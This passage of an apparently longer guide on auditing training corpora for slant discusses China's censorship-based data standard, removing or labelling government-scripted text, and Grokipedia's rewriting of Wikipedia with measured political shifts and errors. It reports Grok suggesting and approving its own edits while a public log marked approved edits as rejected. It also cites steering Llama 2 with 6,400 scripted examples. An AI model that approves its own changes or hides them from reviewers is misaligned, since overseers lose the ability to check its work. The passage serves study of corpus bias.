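Much of the list of risks, including terrorism, pornography, discrimination, trade secrets and privacy, would be unremarkable in other countries. But the first heading is content that violates "socialist core values", which includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and undermining social stability. Democracy is officially one of those values, so the standard protects the word "democracy" while excluding text that argues for replacing the system the government calls democratic. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), a translation of a draft companion standard published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, comments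 that "safety" in the draft includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

The 5% rule removes far more than the text it targets. If 60 of a newspaper's 1,000 articles contain material on the list, the developer loses all 1,000, including articles on football and the weather. If only 40 do, the developer removes those 40 and keeps the rest. A publisher that wants Chinese developers to use its work therefore has a reason to stay under the limit.

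The human check is statistically sound. If only 95% of the items in a corpus were acceptable, a random sample of 4,000 would have about a 1 in 500 chance of reaching 96%. An auditor with a different standard of neutrality could use the same sample size and check each source separately, but replace the list.

The standard also limits refusals. Developers need at least 500 test questions that their models should answer, including questions about China's political system, beliefs, image and history. A model that complies must therefore discuss the political system after training on text that excludes writing by the system's most determined opponents.

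Chinese state bodies have gone beyond removing text and built corpora that express approved values, which developers can add to their training data. Such a corpus may not need to be large. Training Llama 2 on 6,400 examples of scripted news shifted most of its answers, though these examples came last in its training, which may have strengthened their effect.

A government can use the same method to resist another state's influence. Taiwan, which shares a language with a far more populous neighbour, has worked on its own corpus. Text from Taiwan, where people can criticise both governments, would fill gaps in a Chinese-language corpus. But officials who choose text to counter Beijing could leave out the best arguments of Taiwanese people who want closer ties with the mainland, so an auditor should search for those arguments too.

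### Removing or labelling scripted text

A builder who wants to estimate what people would have written without coercion has a reason to remove government-scripted text. Finding it requires comparing documents as well as checking a list of official websites, because most of the copies that Waight and colleagues found were on other sites.

Removing every copy, though, would leave a model bad at explaining the Chinese government's position, and it might not recognise the government's phrases when a user pasted them in. Keeping one copy of each script avoids most of this because the government's argument stays in the corpus. If a corpus has 1,000 copies of an editorial in favour of police cameras, along with 250 other documents for cameras and 250 against, the count is 1,250 documents for and 250 against. With one copy of the editorial, it is 251 for and 250 against.

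Labelling keeps all the text and adds a line at the start of each copy, such as "A government department distributed this article to newspapers." The model might learn to connect the claims in these articles with their source, or it might learn the claims and ignore the line. A builder can find out which happens by running the small experiment from the model tests, training one copy of a model on labelled text and another on the same text without labels.

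Labels depend on good records. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, China's companion standard for training data requires every data sample to carry information about its source, such as a web address or the name of an organisation. Even that wouldn't identify a script that a commercial website had copied, because the record would show only the website.

The label also has to apply to text from every government. If the rule is "text that a government scripted or selected for publication", it covers a press release from an American agency that a local newspaper prints unchanged. A builder who labels only Chinese examples has adopted a viewpoint and should declare it.

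### Rewriting text with a model

Rewriting is supposed to keep a document's information and correct only its faults. In 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, proposed doing this to all recorded human knowledge. Grok would add missing information and delete errors, and xAI would then retrain the model on the result, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*. Musk also asked users of X to send in "divisive facts" for training, meaning statements that are "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Even if every statement were true, facts chosen because they annoy one side would not be a neutral sample.

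The public can see what this kind of rewriting produces in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Grokipedia doesn't show whether xAI retrained Grok on rewritten text. Musk said Grok looks at a page, works out what is true, partly true, false or missing, and rewrites the page accordingly (Fortune, 2025). *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) found that the first release drew heavily on Wikipedia, sometimes word for word. Its articles were longer than Wikipedia's and had more citations, but many more of those citations were to questionable sources.

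A rewrite can be accurate and still change the slant. In 2019 Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law against most abortions. Wikipedia's sentence reports the signing, while Grokipedia's begins by calling DeWine "a longstanding pro-life advocate", which may be true. A program that estimates whether an author supports conservatives gave Wikipedia's sentence a probability close to 0 and Grokipedia's close to 1.

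*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians. It defines an article's lean as the average probability that the article's author supports conservatives minus the average probability that the author supports liberals. In February 2026, Grokipedia's biographies leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of Republicans, but for only 53% of Democrats.

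The politicians' voting records explain the pattern better than favouritism towards Republicans does. Koch and Posztos used a standard score for votes in Congress, where negative numbers are liberal and positive ones conservative. The shift in lean from Wikipedia to Grokipedia was about 0.067 + 0.227 × the score. The lean therefore hardly changes for a moderate Democrat at −0.3, moves left by about 0.07 for a very liberal one at −0.6, and moves right by about 0.18 for a Republican at 0.5. Lean rose about twice as steeply with ideology on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia.

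Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. They also acknowledge that their program can't distinguish supporting a position from describing it, so an article might score as more conservative just because it says more about a conservative's policies. The DeWine sentence looks like framing, but one example isn't enough to show how much of the pattern is framing.

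An auditor who looked only at the overall average would have missed all this. The average shift was 0.002 across the 98,013 biographies that Koch and Posztos could match, most of which are not about American politicians.

In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) looked beyond the United States. They asked four models to rate pairs of articles about 1,394 members of governments, using a definition of neutrality close to Wikipedia's own policy.

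| Model acting as judge | Wikipedia articles rated neutral | Grokipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 35% | 15% |
| Grok | 70% | 66% |
| Mistral | 87% | 79% |
| DeepSeek | 90% | 84% |

All four judges, including the model behind Grokipedia, rated Wikipedia better. Since the definition could have favoured Wikipedia, Vlahos and colleagues repeated the ratings for 100 pairs without the definition, and 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same. However, they did not compare the ratings with human judgements, and the ratings varied far more between judges than between the two encyclopedias.

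Unusually, the study also covers attitudes to democracy. Grokipedia described politicians more favourably if experts rated their parties as more committed to free elections and democratic norms. The effect was 0.12 points on a scale from −2 to +2 for a typical difference between parties. Wikipedia showed no clear effect. Grokipedia's largest effect was 0.22 points in favour of politicians on the economic right.

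Rewriting also introduced factual errors. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, the journalist Bill Adair (2026) reviewed Grokipedia's articles about himself and counted 32 errors in one of them. Another had merged him with a baseball player of the same name. PolitiFact, a fact-checking site that Adair started, found that where Grokipedia's wording differed from Wikipedia's, the new text lacked support or references, or introduced misleading or opinionated claims.

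Still, Adair thinks Wikipedia's editors could learn something from it. Wikipedia's 700-word article on Adair had no errors but also no criticism of Adair's work, and Adair found that Grok was good at finding details on obscure websites. A model could therefore help an auditor find missing material, which is a much smaller job than rewriting the whole page, and a person would check each item before it enters the corpus.

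### Who can inspect the result

The projects differ in their standard of neutrality and in who can check whether they meet it.

| Project | Standard in practice | Who can inspect the text and the changes |
|---|---|---|
| China's national standard | A declared viewpoint, the state's | Developers, regulators and outside evaluators |
| Grokipedia | Whatever Grok judges to be true | Anyone can read the articles, but the record of changes is unreliable |
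| Wikipedia | Due weight | Anyone can read the articles, past versions and editors' arguments |

China's standard is explicit. It sets numerical requirements, and evaluators check the developer's records against them. It requires a service to tell users about things like its limitations, models and algorithms, but not which documents the filters removed. A Chinese critic of the government can therefore find out what the rule is, but not whether a particular essay was removed under it. The American purchasing rule has a similar limit, since it directs its documents to government buyers.

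By contrast, anyone can read Grokipedia, but it is hard to find out how it was produced. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reported that Grok was increasingly both suggesting and approving changes. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, found signs of a mass rewrite on 14 March, after which the public log listed many approved edits as rejected. The log for one article had shown ten edits as approved but later showed nine of them as rejected, although the text appeared to include those nine. The site stopped reviewing edits around 24 April, and Adair reports that updates resumed only in late September.

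These gaps matter beyond Grokipedia's readers. DiResta and Robertson report an estimate that AI systems had cited the site about 356,000 times by March 2026, compared with roughly 25 million times for Wikipedia. Vlahos and colleagues add that future models may train on Grokipedia. A builder who collects web text could therefore include both Wikipedia and a rewritten version of it, and count them as independent sources.

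### Testing again after a change

After any change, the builder should repeat the tests for slant, for omissions and for effects on a model. The slant test needs a different classifier from the one that guided the change. If a builder uses Llama's labels to reweight Dolma to parity, a retest with Llama will show parity no matter how many of its labels are wrong. People should also read a fresh sample.

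In the camera corpus, the builder might remove the 150 documents that the interior ministry paid for and add the 75 interviews, counting each twice. All the interviews oppose the cameras, so the totals change from 600 for and 300 against to 450 on each side. The corpus now meets the equal-space standard, but it could still fail the other tests. Before the change, it might have contained 35 of 50 known arguments. If the interviews add nine and removing the ministry's documents takes away two, it now contains 42.

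Suppose that in the model test, support for cameras is 66% in copies trained on the old version and 55% in copies trained on the new one. With 150 questions, that difference is larger than the margin of error. If the copies trained on the new version also gave more hostile answers about courts or hospitals, the interviews would have had a wider effect than the builder wanted.

The builder should then publish a record of what changed, and never overwrite earlier entries:

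| Change | Reason | Problem found on retesting |
|---|---|---|
| Removed 150 documents | The interior ministry paid for them | Two arguments for cameras disappeared |
| Added 75 interviews, each counted twice | No documents came from people who had been watched | All 75 people live in two cities |

The record should come with the removed documents, or a sample if the law doesn't allow full publication, and the test results from before and after the removal. Critics can then check whether the ministry paid for all 150. The builder can look for independent writers who make the two lost arguments, interview people in other cities, and run the tests again.
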